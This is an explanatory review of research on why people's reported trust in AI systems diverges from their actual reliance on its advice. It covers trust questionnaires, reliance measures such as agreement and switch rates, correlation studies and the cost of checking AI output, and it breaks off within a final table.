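# Reported trust in AI and actual reliance: why they diverge, and whether trust needs expertise or real stakes

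## What are trust and reliance, and how are they measured?

Research on trust in artificial intelligence grew out of earlier work on autopilots, industrial controllers and other automation. It aims to help people use a system where it works and set it aside where it fails. Researchers measure trust by asking people on a questionnaire how much they trust a system, and they measure reliance by recording whether people follow its advice. Reported trust often predicts reliance only weakly. In many online experiments, people also report the same trust whether or not they are told why the system produced its output. This may be because the participants knew too little about the subject or had nothing to lose.

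People's reported trust in a tool can differ from their behavior. Suppose a bank gives a loan officer a tool that recommends approving or refusing each application. On a staff survey, she writes that she does not trust it and rates her confidence in it 2 on a scale from 1 to 7. Over the next month, her decisions match its recommendations on 46 of 50 applications. She may be following a tool she distrusts because she has no time to check every file. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of experiments on AI advice, Raees and Papangelis (2026) note that people sometimes have to rely on a system they do not trust highly. But she may also have reached the same decisions on her own, in which case the match would not show whether the tool influenced her.

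### Attitude, intention and act

In *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, either a machine or another person, will help someone reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Vulnerability means exposure to loss if the trusted party fails, and most definitions of trust require it in some form.

An older definition comes from research on people in organisations. In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions. The person who trusts is willing because they expect the other party to do something that matters to them, whether or not they can monitor or control that party.

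These definitions sound alike, but an attitude is an evaluation, while a willingness is an intention to act. Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen (2024), in *Trust Us*, connect the two in a simple model in which a person decides whether to trust a system by weighing their attitude to it against the risk they see in the situation. Their example, the reverse of the loan officer's case, is a driver who says she trusts her navigation system to find the best route in rush hour but then stays on her usual road.

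Lee and See place trust and reliance in a sequence taken from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein. Beliefs about a system shape an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust is the attitude and reliance is the behaviour. An operator may trust an automatic controller and intend to use it, yet have no time to switch it on. Trust therefore guides reliance but does not determine it, so a researcher cannot infer trust from behaviour alone.

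Reliance is the observable act of following an AI system's advice or using its output. Visser, Peters and colleagues (2023) define it somewhat more loosely in *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI*, as any decision that takes the AI's recommendation into consideration. They also separate trust from trustworthiness, which is a property of the system. People can trust an untrustworthy system, and some won't trust even a very good one.

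Some philosophers would not use the word "trust" for machines at all. They argue that trust involves accepting vulnerability to another party who could betray that trust. An object cannot betray anyone because it understands nothing about anyone's vulnerability, so people can only rely on it. A milder version of the position keeps the word for cases where people attribute intentions to the AI. Most empirical researchers still use "trust", though with little agreement on its meaning. In the supplementary materials to their survey of trust studies, Vereschak, Bailly and Caramiaux (2021) count nine uses of the attitude definition (about 11% of their sample) and five of the willingness definition (about 6%).

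### One word for two measurements

Because researchers use the word "trust" loosely, studies of trust can measure different things. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2022) compare two experiments in *Trust and Reliance in XAI*, a position paper on explainable AI. Lai and Tan (2019) asked people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive with the help of a model's predictions. Lai and Tan defined trust as the percentage of cases in which people relied on the prediction, and found that heatmaps and example-based explanations raised it. Cheng and colleagues (2019) gave people different interfaces to a university admissions algorithm and measured trust with a survey scale. Showing people the algorithm's inner workings improved their understanding of it but did not change their trust.

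The two results share a key word but need not conflict, because Lai and Tan measured behaviour and Cheng and colleagues measured an attitude. The tasks also differed, so the comparison cannot show that the choice of measure produced the difference. Scharowski and colleagues warn that researchers who use only questionnaires may wrongly assume that people will rely on the system, while those who measure only behaviour may wrongly infer that people trust it.

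In *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development*, Baltes, Speith and colleagues (2025) find that software engineering articles rarely define trust explicitly, and that work on AI assistants equates it with the likelihood of accepting generated content. A programmer who accepts a suggested function and then tests every line would count as trusting by that measure.

Other authors use "trust" for both, writing "perceived trust" for the questionnaire answer and "demonstrated" or "behavioural" trust for the act. The terms "reported trust" and "reliance" are plainer and do not suggest that the act is a kind of trust.

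### What trust questionnaires ask

The questionnaire that AI researchers use most often to measure trust predates modern AI systems. Jian, Bisantz and Drury published it in 2000 as a scale of trust between people and automation. Respondents rate 12 statements from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Seven express trust, such as confidence in the system or a belief that it is dependable, and five express distrust. Other surveys ask how much respondents trust the AI, or whether the algorithm helps them reach their goals. Some also ask whether respondents understand what the algorithm should do, but Wisniewski and colleagues point out that such understanding may contribute to trust without being a measure of it.

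Researchers usually adapt the Jian scale for AI by changing a word or two, so that "the system" becomes "the artificial intelligence". Small changes of wording can alter what a scale measures, but few studies check whether they do. In *To Trust or Distrust AI*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2025) tested this with 1,485 participants in the United States. They used four short videos. Two showed a chatbot answering basic questions, either correctly or with blunders such as calling the sky brown. The other two showed an automated car either driving safely through a city or seeming not to slow down for a pedestrian at a crossing. Each participant watched one chatbot video and one car video, one showing a good system and the other a bad one, and filled in the questionnaire after each.

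The scale clearly distinguished good systems from bad ones. On the seven trust items, the mean score was 4.57 for the accurate chatbot and 2.00 for the inaccurate one, and the two cars scored 4.10 and 2.06. The items were also consistent with one another. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of internal consistency for which values above 0.8 count as good, was 0.94 for the trust items and 0.88 for the distrust items.

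The trouble lay in adding the items up. Jian and colleagues had treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of one line, since in their data the two correlated almost perfectly, at about −0.95. In the new data the correlation was −0.70. Scharowski and colleagues then compared a statistical model with one underlying factor to a model with separate factors for trust and distrust:

| Fit index | Standard for good fit | One factor | Two factors |
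|---|---|---|---|
| RMSEA (error of approximation) | below 0.06 | 0.157 | 0.103 |
| SRMR (average residual) | at most 0.08 | 0.085 | 0.051 |
| CFI (comparative fit) | at least 0.95 | 0.887 | 0.952 |

Scharowski and colleagues recommend reporting separate trust and distrust scores and never merging them. The two-factor model fits better than a single-factor one, but it still misses the standard on RMSEA, a measure of model fit. They acknowledge that the split could also come from the wording of the items, because people sometimes misread or skip over negatively worded statements, and that alone can make such items cluster together.

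Combining trust and distrust into one score loses information. A person who has never used a chatbot has little reason to trust or distrust it, while someone who trusts it to write poems but distrusts its scientific references has reason to do both. The two could get the same middling score, though they would probably use the chatbot quite differently. The validation study could not test this, because its participants watched systems and never had to decide whether to rely on one. It established that the questionnaire's scores distinguish a good system from a plainly bad one, but not that they predict behaviour.

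Answering a questionnaire about trust might also change how people then behave, which psychologists call the question-behaviour effect. A loan officer who has just written that she distrusts an AI tool might check its next recommendation more carefully. If so, giving the questionnaire before the task would partly create the link between trust and reliance that the study reports.

Schrills, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Questioning trust in AI research*, tested whether answering a trust questionnaire changes how people then use an AI. Their 149 participants made decisions about patterns in abstract images called Kandinsky Figures, with recommendations from an AI. The experiment varied the questionnaire's length and whether people answered it before the first or second block of decisions. Neither had a detectable effect on how often people agreed with the AI or how long they took. With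 about 37 people in each of four groups, the experiment could have missed a small effect, but its results give no reason to think that questionnaires seriously distort the behaviour that follows. Correlations between trust and dependence on the AI were notably low, and people's dependence matched the system's reliability as stated in the instructions.

### Measures of reliance

The simplest behavioural measure is the agreement rate, the share of decisions in which a person's final answer matches the AI's. It requires only the final answers, but the two will match much of the time even if the person never sees the AI's advice. For example, if a person and an AI are each right in 75% of two-option decisions and their errors are unrelated, they will both be right in 56% of cases and both wrong in 6%, so they will agree in about 62%.

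The switch rate is the share of initial disagreements in which the person changes to the AI's answer. To compute it, a researcher must know what the person thought before seeing the advice. *Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a one-step setup, in which people see the AI's suggestion immediately, from a two-step setup, in which they first submit their own decision. The switch rate can't be computed from a one-step setup, which doesn't record who initially disagreed with the AI. Someone who switched to the AI's answer looks the same in the data as someone who held it all along.

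The two-step setup makes people work out an answer before they see the advice, whereas many real tools show their output immediately. People who have already committed to an answer may defend it, or may spot an error in the advice that they would otherwise have missed. A switch rate measured in the laboratory may therefore poorly predict what the same person would do with the same tool at work.

When the answer is a number, researchers use the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from their first estimate toward the advice, as a fraction of the distance between the two. If someone values a house at 200,000, sees an AI estimate of 240,000 and settles on 230,000, the weight of advice is 0.75. This measure also requires people to give an estimate before they see the advice.

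None of these measures accounts for whether the advice was correct. Overreliance means accepting AI advice that is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting AI advice that is right. Appropriate reliance means accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice. To measure any of the three, researchers must know the correct answer to every question.

### Twenty decisions

This example shows how the measures relate to each other. A person makes 20 two-option decisions with an AI that is right in 15 of them. The person accepts 13 of the AI's 15 right answers and 3 of its 5 wrong ones. The person's first answer differs from the AI's in 8 decisions, and the person switches to the AI's answer in 4 of them.

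| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | (13 + 3) of 20 | 80% |
| Switch rate | 4 of 8 | 50% |
| Overreliance | 3 of 5 | 60% |
| Underreliance | 2 of 15 | 13% |
| Final accuracy | (13 + 2) of 20 | 75% |

The person ended up with 15 right answers out of 20 by accepting 13 correct recommendations and rejecting 2 wrong ones. With only two options, rejecting a wrong answer means choosing the right one. Their final accuracy of 75% is the same as the AI's alone, because they also rejected 2 correct recommendations, which offset the 2 errors they caught. Someone who accepted all 20 recommendations without reading them would also score 75%, with an overreliance of 100% and an underreliance of zero.

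The agreement rate looks high, but 12 of the 16 matches were there before the advice appeared. And even all five figures together leave open whether the advice helped. They fit at least two quite different people:

| | Person A | Person B |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were right | 17 of 20 (85%) | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| Changed a wrong answer to right advice | 1 | 4 |
| Changed a right answer to wrong advice | 3 | 0 |
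| Kept a wrong answer against right advice | 2 | 2 |
| Kept a right answer against wrong advice | 2 | 2 |
| Final accuracy | 75% | 75% |

Person A and Person B have the same figures in the earlier table, but Person A, who was better than the AI, lost ten points by relying on it, while Person B, who was much worse than the AI, gained twenty.

Schemmer and colleagues (2023) proposed two measures that separate such cases. Relative AI reliance is how often a person changes a wrong initial answer after receiving correct advice, which is 1 of 3 times for person A and 4 of 6 for person B. Relative self-reliance is how often a person keeps a correct initial answer after receiving wrong advice, which is 2 of 5 times for person A and 2 of 2 for person B. Appropriate reliance in this sense is the skill of telling good advice from bad, and agreement that existed from the start does not count towards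 it.

Authors define even the familiar terms differently. Raees and Papangelis list a formula for overreliance that counts only the correct first answers a person changed to wrong ones because of the AI, and divides that count by the number of times the person and the AI initially disagreed. Under that formula, person A's overreliance is 3 of 8, or 38%, and person B's is zero. The simpler formula gives 60% for both. Percentages from different papers can be compared only if they use the same denominator.

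### How recent experiments measure reliance

Raees and Papangelis searched two databases for experiments published since 2018 that measured appropriate reliance through behaviour. The search returned 729 results. They kept 22 studies, most of them from 2023 to 2025, and sorted them by what each study counts as appropriate reliance.

Ten studies take what the review calls the traditional view, which is based on the advice and the final answer. Following wrong advice is overreliance, and rejecting right advice is underreliance. This view does not distinguish person A from person B. Another ten take the appropriateness view, Schemmer and colleagues' approach, which counts only decisions where either the first answer or the advice was correct, but not both. The remaining two take the dominance view of Cabitza and colleagues (2023), which treats the AI as an influence on the person and assesses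 whether that influence did good or harm. On that view, person A had three harmful changes and one beneficial one, while person B had four beneficial changes and no harmful ones. Researchers have applied this view mostly in high-stakes fields such as medicine.

The 22 studies combine measures in different ways. Sixteen report the accuracy of final decisions, 13 report overreliance and only eight report underreliance, so there is more evidence about people accepting too much AI advice than too little. Eight report an agreement rate and eight a switch rate. Twenty use a two-step setup and four use a one-step setup, in some cases as one part of a larger study. Many also use questionnaires, but Raees and Papangelis conclude that these do not necessarily show whether a person relies on the AI appropriately. These counts do not represent all reliance experiments, because the review excluded those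 that measured only agreement, switching or accuracy.

Nearly all these measures depend on each question having one right answer and on the person either accepting or rejecting the advice, as when someone decides on a loan or identifies a bird. They work badly for a draft letter from a language model, because the user may keep half of it and rewrite the rest. Raees and Papangelis count measures for generative AI among the least explored parts of the subject.

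The choice of participants is a more serious limit. Twenty of the 22 studies used novices, mostly crowd workers recruited and paid online, and only two used people with knowledge of the domain or of AI. In about 45% of the studies, the task was unrelated to the participants' expertise. In half of the papers, the researchers acknowledge the problem of testing lay people on tasks that are outside their expertise or have no stakes for them. The experiments with the most careful measures of reliance therefore provide very little evidence about someone like the loan officer, who knows her subject and is responsible for her decisions.

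## How closely does reported trust match reliance?

People who report more trust in an AI system tend to follow its advice a little more often. Researchers usually measure this link with a correlation, r, which runs from −1 through 0 (no linear relationship) to 1 (a perfect one). Two experiments from 2026 found correlations of 0.25 and 0.425 between reported trust and reliance, and the average over older studies of automation is 0.15. All three values need careful interpretation, and other results contradict one of them.

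### Predicting which students will drop out

Spillner and colleagues measured how far reported trust and reliance overlap. They recruited 300 people through Prolific, a platform for paid online studies, and analysed 298 after two ran out of time. Participants imagined working in a university's student support office. They saw a table for each of 15 second-year students, showing grades, exams taken and passed, family background, earlier degrees and tuition debts. They then predicted whether the student would graduate or drop out, so that the office could give extra support to those at risk. The records came from a dataset of students in Portugal whose outcomes were known, so every case had a right answer.

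An AI gave its own prediction each time, but the participant made the final decision. Spillner and colleagues wanted an AI about as accurate as the participants, so that each could be right in some cases where the other was wrong. Real machine-learning models easily scored above 95% on these data, and participants would nearly always do best to accept the answers of a model that good. People in a pilot study had scored 70%, so the researchers simulated an AI by fixing its predictions in advance and making 4 of the 15 wrong, for an accuracy of 73%.

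The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. About half used a one-step setup and the rest a two-step setup. Within each half, some people saw only the prediction, while others also saw an explanation that listed the three facts about the student that pointed most strongly to the predicted outcome and highlighted them in the table. Participants didn't learn whether their decisions were right until the study was over. After the last case, they all filled in a shortened Human-Computer Trust questionnaire, which uses a 5-point scale and covers topics such as the system's reliability and technical competence.

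Reported trust averaged 3.22, slightly above the midpoint. Participants' final decisions matched the AI's in 73% of cases, and those who had given a first answer switched to the AI's in 35% of the cases where they disagreed with it. Reported trust correlated with the agreement rate at r = 0.25, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.14 to 0.35. Its correlation with the switch rate was also 0.25, but with a wider interval (0.09 to 0.39) because only the 146 people in the two-step groups had a switch rate.

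A correlation of 0.25 means that the two measures share about 6% of their variance (0.25 squared). A participant whose reported trust was one standard deviation above average (0.63 points on the 5-point scale) would agree with the AI on about half a decision more out of 15 than a participant with average trust. If both measures follow a bell curve and two participants are picked at random, there is about a 58% chance that the more trusting one agreed with the AI more often, compared with 50% if trust and agreement were unrelated.

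The agreement rate and the switch rate correlated with each other much more strongly, at 0.70. Some of that correlation comes from how the rates are calculated, since both use the same 15 decisions and both rise whenever a participant switches to the AI's answer. The questionnaire has no such overlap with either rate, so the higher correlation alone doesn't show that the two behavioural measures capture one thing and the questionnaire another.

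The correlation also doesn't show whether trust or agreement with the AI came first. Participants rated their trust after making all their decisions, so agreement may have produced trust. Spillner and colleagues suggest that some people may have reported higher trust because the AI kept predicting what they already thought.

### Why a weak correlation can mislead

Researchers who want to show that two measures capture the same thing usually look for a correlation above 0.70, or sometimes above 0.50. Because 0.25 is well below both, Spillner and colleagues conclude that reported trust and reliance are distinct. That conclusion fits the definitions, but the low correlation alone is not enough to establish it, because two measures of the same thing can correlate weakly if one is noisy or if the people in the sample hardly differ.

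Each participant made only 15 decisions, so much of the variation in agreement rates could be luck, which a questionnaire can't predict. If every participant had the same 73.3% chance of agreeing with the AI on every case, their agreement rates would still differ by luck, with a standard deviation of about 0.114. The standard deviation in the experiment was 0.125. On this rough comparison, lasting differences between people account for only about a sixth of the variance, and luck for the rest. The real share from lasting differences is probably larger, because some cases were easier than others, which narrows the spread that luck produces.

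The switch rate has a similar weakness. If the AI and a participant make unrelated errors at the rates in this experiment, they will initially disagree in about 6 of the 15 cases, so a single change of mind moves the participant's switch rate by about 17 percentage points.

Statisticians describe the effect of noise with a simple formula. The reliability of a measure, in their sense of the word, is the share of its variance that reflects real differences between people. The correlation a researcher observes is then the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities:

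observed r = true r × √(reliability of measure 1 × reliability of measure 2)

If the true correlation between trust and a tendency to follow advice were 0.50, and reliability were 0.90 for the questionnaire and 0.30 for the agreement rate, the observed correlation would be 0.50 × √(0.90 × 0.30), or about 0.26. These inputs are only illustrative, but the result nearly matches the correlation observed in the student-dropout experiment. The true correlation there could be about twice as strong as the observed one.

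A correlation also shrinks when one of the things measured varies little. Height predicts success at basketball fairly well among adults in general, but much less well among professional players, who are nearly all tall. Everyone in the student-dropout experiment judged the same AI on the same 15 cases without feedback, and about two thirds of them probably had trust scores between 2.6 and 3.9. A correlation of 0.50 in a varied group would fall to about 0.28 in a group whose trust scores were half as spread out. An experiment in which some people used an excellent system and others a terrible one would probably show a closer match between trust and reliance, because both would vary more.

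Better evidence that trust and reliance are separate comes from factors that change one but not the other. Spillner and colleagues found two such factors. Asking people for a first answer increased overreliance but had no overall effect on reported trust. Participants who said they knew more about the subject reported more trust in the AI but did not rely on it more than others did. The second finding is less secure, because a noisy measure of reliance could easily hide a small difference.

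### A stronger correlation in fact-checking

*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) reports a closer match. Its 208 online participants each judged eight factual claims with the help of an AI's verdict, choosing each time whether to use the verdict or do more research. Participants who trusted the AI more tended to use a larger share of its verdicts (r = 0.425), and trust accounted for about 18% of the variance in that share. For a sample of this size, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation is about 0.31 to 0.53.

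This figure may be higher than 0.25 for two reasons. Participants chose directly whether to rely on the AI, so coincidental agreement was less of a problem than in the student-dropout task. The trust questionnaire was also closer to behaviour, because four of its ten statements were about depending on the system or acting on its information, for example whether the respondent would hesitate to use what it supplied. In Lee and See's sequence, these statements are nearer to intention than to attitude.

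There is a problem with the result, however. Warren and colleagues divided their participants into three groups, which saw different kinds of explanation or none, and they also give the correlation within each group. All three are negative. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a doctoral thesis by one of the study's co-authors, adds the average trust scores:

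| Group | People | Mean trust (10 to 50) | AI verdicts used | Correlation of trust with use of the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation of the AI's uncertainty | 70 | 33.4 | 51.8% | −0.35 |
| Explanation of the verdict | 69 | 33.9 | 57.8% | −0.17 |
| No explanation | 69 | 32.0 | 54.2% | −0.35 |
| Everyone | 208 | 33.1 | 54.6% | 0.425 |

These correlations can't all be right. A correlation can be negative within every group and positive overall, but only if some groups have both much higher trust and much higher reliance than others. Here the three groups have almost the same trust and reliance. Their differences could shift the overall correlation by only about 0.01, so if the negative correlations within the groups were right, the overall correlation would be near −0.29.

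The positive figure fits the other results better. Participants who trusted the AI more said they used the underlying evidence less (r = −0.29), and Sun also reports that people accepted the AI's verdict in 64% of decisions when they did not use the evidence, compared with 50% when they did. The three negative values also average −0.29, the same as the correlation between trust and use of evidence. They may be group figures for evidence use, mislabelled as agreement with the AI, but this explanation does not appear in either text.

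Sun submitted the thesis in July 2026, six months after the first version of the paper. The revised study in it reports the same overall correlation and the same three negative ones, with no explanation of the inconsistency between them, so 0.425 should count as provisional. The thesis describes the questionnaire as a measure of "subjective reliance" instead of trust. That label fits the statements about acting on the AI's information better than it fits others, such as whether the AI is honest or its developers had good intentions.

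### Older research on automation

Psychologists were comparing trust with behaviour long before chatbots, mostly in studies of alarms, automatic controllers and detection aids. Patton (2023) collected their published correlations in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*. Researchers in this field usually call the behaviour "dependence". In some studies it meant switching on an automatic system, and in others acting on an alert or accepting the absence of one.

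The average correlation was 0.15, so trust accounted for about 2% of the variance in dependence. The 25 individual values ranged from −0.23 to 0.71, probably in large part because some samples were tiny. The value of 0.71 comes from an experiment with six people, whose data are compatible with anything from a weak negative correlation to an almost perfect positive one. One paper with larger samples, of 120 and 360 people, supplied five of the 25 values, all between 0.09 and 0.44.

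Patton's calculation is simpler than a full meta-analysis. She averaged the correlations as published, so noisy measures and narrow ranges lower her average. Several of the correlations also come from the same participants, with one for alerts and another for the absence of alerts. The average is good evidence that trust ratings have usually predicted dependence poorly in practice, but weaker evidence of how closely the two would match if researchers could measure both perfectly.

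Trust seemed to predict how much people checked on the automation a little better than it predicted reliance. In studies that recorded how often or how long people looked at the automation, more trusting people checked less. The average correlation was −0.31, after Patton excluded an experiment that measured checking differently. This average rests on only three correlations, from samples of 35 and six people, but it resembles the fact-checking result, where more trusting participants used the evidence less. Deciding not to check may depend more directly on trust than accepting a recommendation does, since people can accept a recommendation for many reasons, including having no better idea.

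Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, a journal review of the same question, also found a low average correlation across people. They looked separately at experiments that varied the automation's reliability. More reliable automation raised both trust ratings and dependence, but it raised the ratings twice as fast. Trust and dependence are therefore clearly connected, even though how much a person trusts a system, relative to other people, only weakly predicts how much they will depend on it. The exact ratio means less, because it depends on how one converts points on a rating scale and percentages of decisions into a common unit.

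### When people rate their trust after every decision

All the correlations so far compare one person with another. There is stronger evidence that the same person relies on an AI more at moments when they trust it more.

Srinivasan and Thomason (2025), in *Adjust for Trust*, had people with university degrees answer school science questions and medical doctors diagnose patients from lists of symptoms. On each of 30 problems, participants gave a first answer, saw the AI's suggestion and its stated confidence, gave a final answer and then learned which answer was correct. They rated their trust from 0 to 10 after each problem. Srinivasan and Thomason compared each rating with what the person did on the next problem, and report a strong correlation between trust and switching to the AI's answer.

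When the doctors' trust was high, they accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. Knowing its doctors' current trust would help a hospital predict when they were likely to accept an error.

Several features of this design favour a close match between reported trust and reliance. People rated their trust immediately before the decision the rating was meant to predict, rather than giving one overall judgement in a questionnaire at the end of the study. Feedback after every problem gave them good reason to change their minds about the AI, so their trust could vary. The researchers counted only decisions in which the person had first disagreed with the AI, which excluded the cases where trust made no difference.

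The results do not show that trust caused the changes in reliance. A doctor who has just seen the AI miss a diagnosis may both lower her rating and examine the next suggestion more carefully, and she might have been more careful even if nobody had asked her for a rating. The high-trust decisions may also come disproportionately from doctors who were more trusting throughout, in which case part of the gap reflects differences between people. With 20 doctors in each condition, a few unusual participants could affect the results. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that reported trust is unrelated to reliance.

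### Is there a trust-reliance paradox?

Schmitt, Wambsganss and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Trust Reliance Paradox?*, ran an experiment in which 156 people received correct or incorrect advice from an algorithm. People trusted the incorrect advice less, but they still adapted their answers to it. The researchers called this a paradoxical gap between stated trust and actual behaviour.

The finding matters for safety because it means that people may notice something wrong with a system and still be misled by it. But it is a paradox only if lower trust should mean no reliance. Someone whose trust drops from 5 to 4 on a 7-point scale still trusts the system somewhat, and may reasonably move part of the way towards its answer. Trust and reliance also moved together in another of the experiment's results, which points against a paradox. Telling people how accurate the system was raised both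 trust and reliance among those who received incorrect advice, and lowered both among those who received correct advice.

Spillner and colleagues found no clear sign of the paradox in their own data. Their correlations were small but positive, and Schaffer and colleagues had earlier found a similar value with a different workflow. Spillner and colleagues think it more likely that trust is one of several influences on reliance, and the evidence so far fits this explanation better. In a true paradox, people would rely on a system more as they trusted it less, and the only recent figures showing that pattern are the three doubtful ones from the fact-checking study.

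The idea of a paradox holds up only in that reliance lags behind reported trust. Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026), in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, reviewed six studies of AI advice in risky situations and concluded that when reported trust falls, reliance often does not fall as much. The main support is an experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues (2024), who deliberately introduced AI errors and found that trust ratings declined modestly and reliance declined less. This agrees with what Patton and Wickens found for automation. It is still weak evidence for a general rule, because most of the six studies did not record what people did after the AI made a mistake.

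### Why use is a weaker measure than reliance

Some studies seem to show a much closer match between trust and behaviour, but they measure use, which is different from relying on a system's output. Choudhury and Shamszare (2023), one of the six studies that Fike and colleagues reviewed, found that trust in ChatGPT strongly predicted whether people adopted it and kept using it. A lawyer who asks a chatbot for relevant cases every day, and looks up each one before citing it, uses it heavily but relies on it very little. Her colleague may ask it only one question a year but rely entirely on the answer, pasting it into a contract without checking it.

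Surveys can also inflate the correlation between trust and use when respondents report both. People like to appear consistent, so someone who has just said they trust a tool may exaggerate how often they use it. Some people also give high ratings to almost any statement. Neither habit affects a log of the decisions people actually made.

For the same reasons, a rise in use alongside flat or falling trust would not show that people had begun to rely on systems they distrust. Suppose that 40 of a bank's 100 loan officers choose to consult its AI tool and accept 80% of its recommendations. The bank then builds the tool into the software that every officer must open, and the 60 new users, who are more sceptical, accept 30%. Use rises from 40% to 100%, but if all the officers handle the same number of applications, the share of displayed recommendations they accept falls from 80% to 50%. Average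 trust among users would also fall, even though no officer had changed their mind.

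## Why do people rely on AI they distrust, or ignore AI they trust?

People weigh more than trust when deciding whether to follow an AI system's advice. They also consider how good their own answer is, how much work it would take to check the AI's, whom else they could ask, and who will take the blame for a mistake. Any of these can lead people to rely on an AI they distrust or ignore one they trust. A person can also seem to follow the AI when they reached the same answer on their own.

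### Comparing the AI with oneself

Suppose a loan officer thinks her bank's AI tool is right 60% of the time and that she would be right only 50% of the time without it, so she follows the tool. Her colleague thinks the tool is right 85% of the time, but he thinks he is right 90% of the time, so he uses his own judgement. He would report more trust in the tool on a questionnaire than she would. In an office full of such pairs, a researcher would find that people who trusted the tool more relied on it less, even though everyone was acting sensibly on their beliefs.

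This idea goes back to the psychologists John Lee and Neville Moray. In his doctoral thesis, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, which Moray supervised, Lee (1992) studied people running a simulated pasteurisation plant. They could run it manually or use three automatic controllers, and they rated their trust in the controllers and their confidence in their own manual control. Lee's statistical model, based on these two ratings and each operator's individual bias, accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variance in how much people used the three controllers.

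That is far more than the 6% that reported trust explained in the student-dropout experiment, but the figures aren't comparable. Lee's model used data from the same people over time, and models of this type can use a person's earlier choices to predict the next one. This makes it easy to predict the choices of operators who seldom change their habits, whatever they think of the automation.

Later researchers reduced the finding to the rule that people use automation when their trust in it exceeds their self-confidence, and work by hand when their self-confidence is higher. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) credits the rule to Lee and Moray and to de Vries and colleagues (2003), but suggests that the two ratings may not be independent. Self-confidence tends to follow ability, and ability may also affect how much a person trusts the automation.

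Patton tested the rule on 150 undergraduates in a warehouse game. The students had to dispatch trucks as the trucks filled up, while also matching the barcodes of incoming packages. An automatic alert, correct for 86% of trucks, could signal when to dispatch. After playing with and without the alert, the students chose whether to have it on for the next round. They made this choice once in an easy version of the game and once in a hard one.

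Students who never turned the alert on trusted it less than the others did, but those who turned it on once trusted it about as much as those who turned it on both times. Self-confidence tracked use more closely, falling steadily as use of the alert rose. The gap between self-confidence and trust also differed across all three groups, and was by far the largest among students who never used the alert.

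However, students did not follow the rule literally. On a scale from 1 to 10, their average self-confidence was about one point higher than their average trust, which suggests that most should have worked without the alert, but between 55% and 60% turned it on. Wiczorek and Meyer (2019) also found that people who trusted the automation less than themselves sometimes used it anyway. These results aren't very surprising, because a 6 for trust and a 6 for self-confidence may not mean the same believed accuracy. Patton also collected the ratings after each choice, so using the alert may have changed what students thought of it.

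People often judge their own ability badly. Between the easy and hard versions of the game, students' correct dispatches fell from 63% to 57% and their correct barcode matches from 93% to 81%, but their self-confidence hardly changed (6.55 to 6.33). De Vries and colleagues found that people who planned routes poorly by hand were no more likely to use a planning aid than people who planned them well. Low self-confidence can also mislead people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), a study of AI advice in national security, cites a finding by Chong and colleagues (2022) that people often blame themselves for bad results and keep relying on a poor AI.

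### Agreement without influence

The colleague who ignores the bank's tool will still agree with it most of the time, because both are usually right. If the bank measured reliance by how often they agree, it would conclude that he relies heavily on the tool, even though the tool has never changed his mind.

The same doubt applies to the loan officer who distrusted her tool but matched it on 46 of 50 applications. Suppose the bank had recorded her decisions before it showed her the recommendations. If 44 of them matched, she changed her mind in only 2 of the 6 disagreements, and her behaviour fits her distrust quite well. If only 20 matched, she changed her mind in 26 of the 30 disagreements, so she relies heavily on a tool she distrusts.

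Spillner and colleagues make the same point about agreement rates, and their experiment allows a rough estimate of the effect. Participants' first answers were right 67% of the time. If their errors were unrelated to the AI's, those first answers would have matched the AI's on nearly 9 of the 15 cases. Participants ended up agreeing with the AI on about 11, so by this estimate about four fifths of the agreement existed before the AI could influence them.

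People can also agree with an AI's answer but dislike its reasons. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) gave 121 people eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to leave a stable job for an art residency. Three chatbots replied to each dilemma, and the researchers tailored the replies to each participant's answers on a values questionnaire. One chatbot recommended the decision that the participant's values favoured and justified it with those values. Another recommended the same decision for reasons the participant cared less about. The third used the participant's values to argue for the opposite decision.

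When participants chose which chatbot they would ask for advice, they picked the last one most often, in 40% of cases. Matching someone's decision is therefore not enough to make them want a chatbot's advice. Park and colleagues inferred each "favoured" decision from the questionnaire, so participants might have decided otherwise. But the experiment suggests one way a person could repeatedly agree with an AI and still give it a low rating.

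### The cost of checking

Someone who expects an AI to be wrong fairly often may still accept its output unchecked, because checking takes time and effort. A simple rule describes when this makes sense. Let p be the chance, in the person's opinion, that the AI is right. Let L be the loss from an error and c the cost of a check that always finds errors. Accepting without a check brings an expected loss of (1 − p) × L. Checking costs c whether or not there is anything to find. Assuming that errors are easy to fix once found, a person who wants to keep the expected cost down will accept unchecked when:

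(1 − p) × L < c

If p is 0.7, L is 1 and c is 0.4, the expected loss from accepting is 0.3, which is less than the cost of checking. The person accepts the output while believing that it has a 30% chance of being wrong. The table compares this case with two others:

| Believed chance that the AI is right | Loss from an error | Cost of a check | Expected loss if unchecked | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
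| 70% | 1 | 0.40 | 0.30 | Accept |
| 70% | 1 | 0.20 | 0.30 | Check |
| 95% | 1 | 0.02 | 0.05 | Check |

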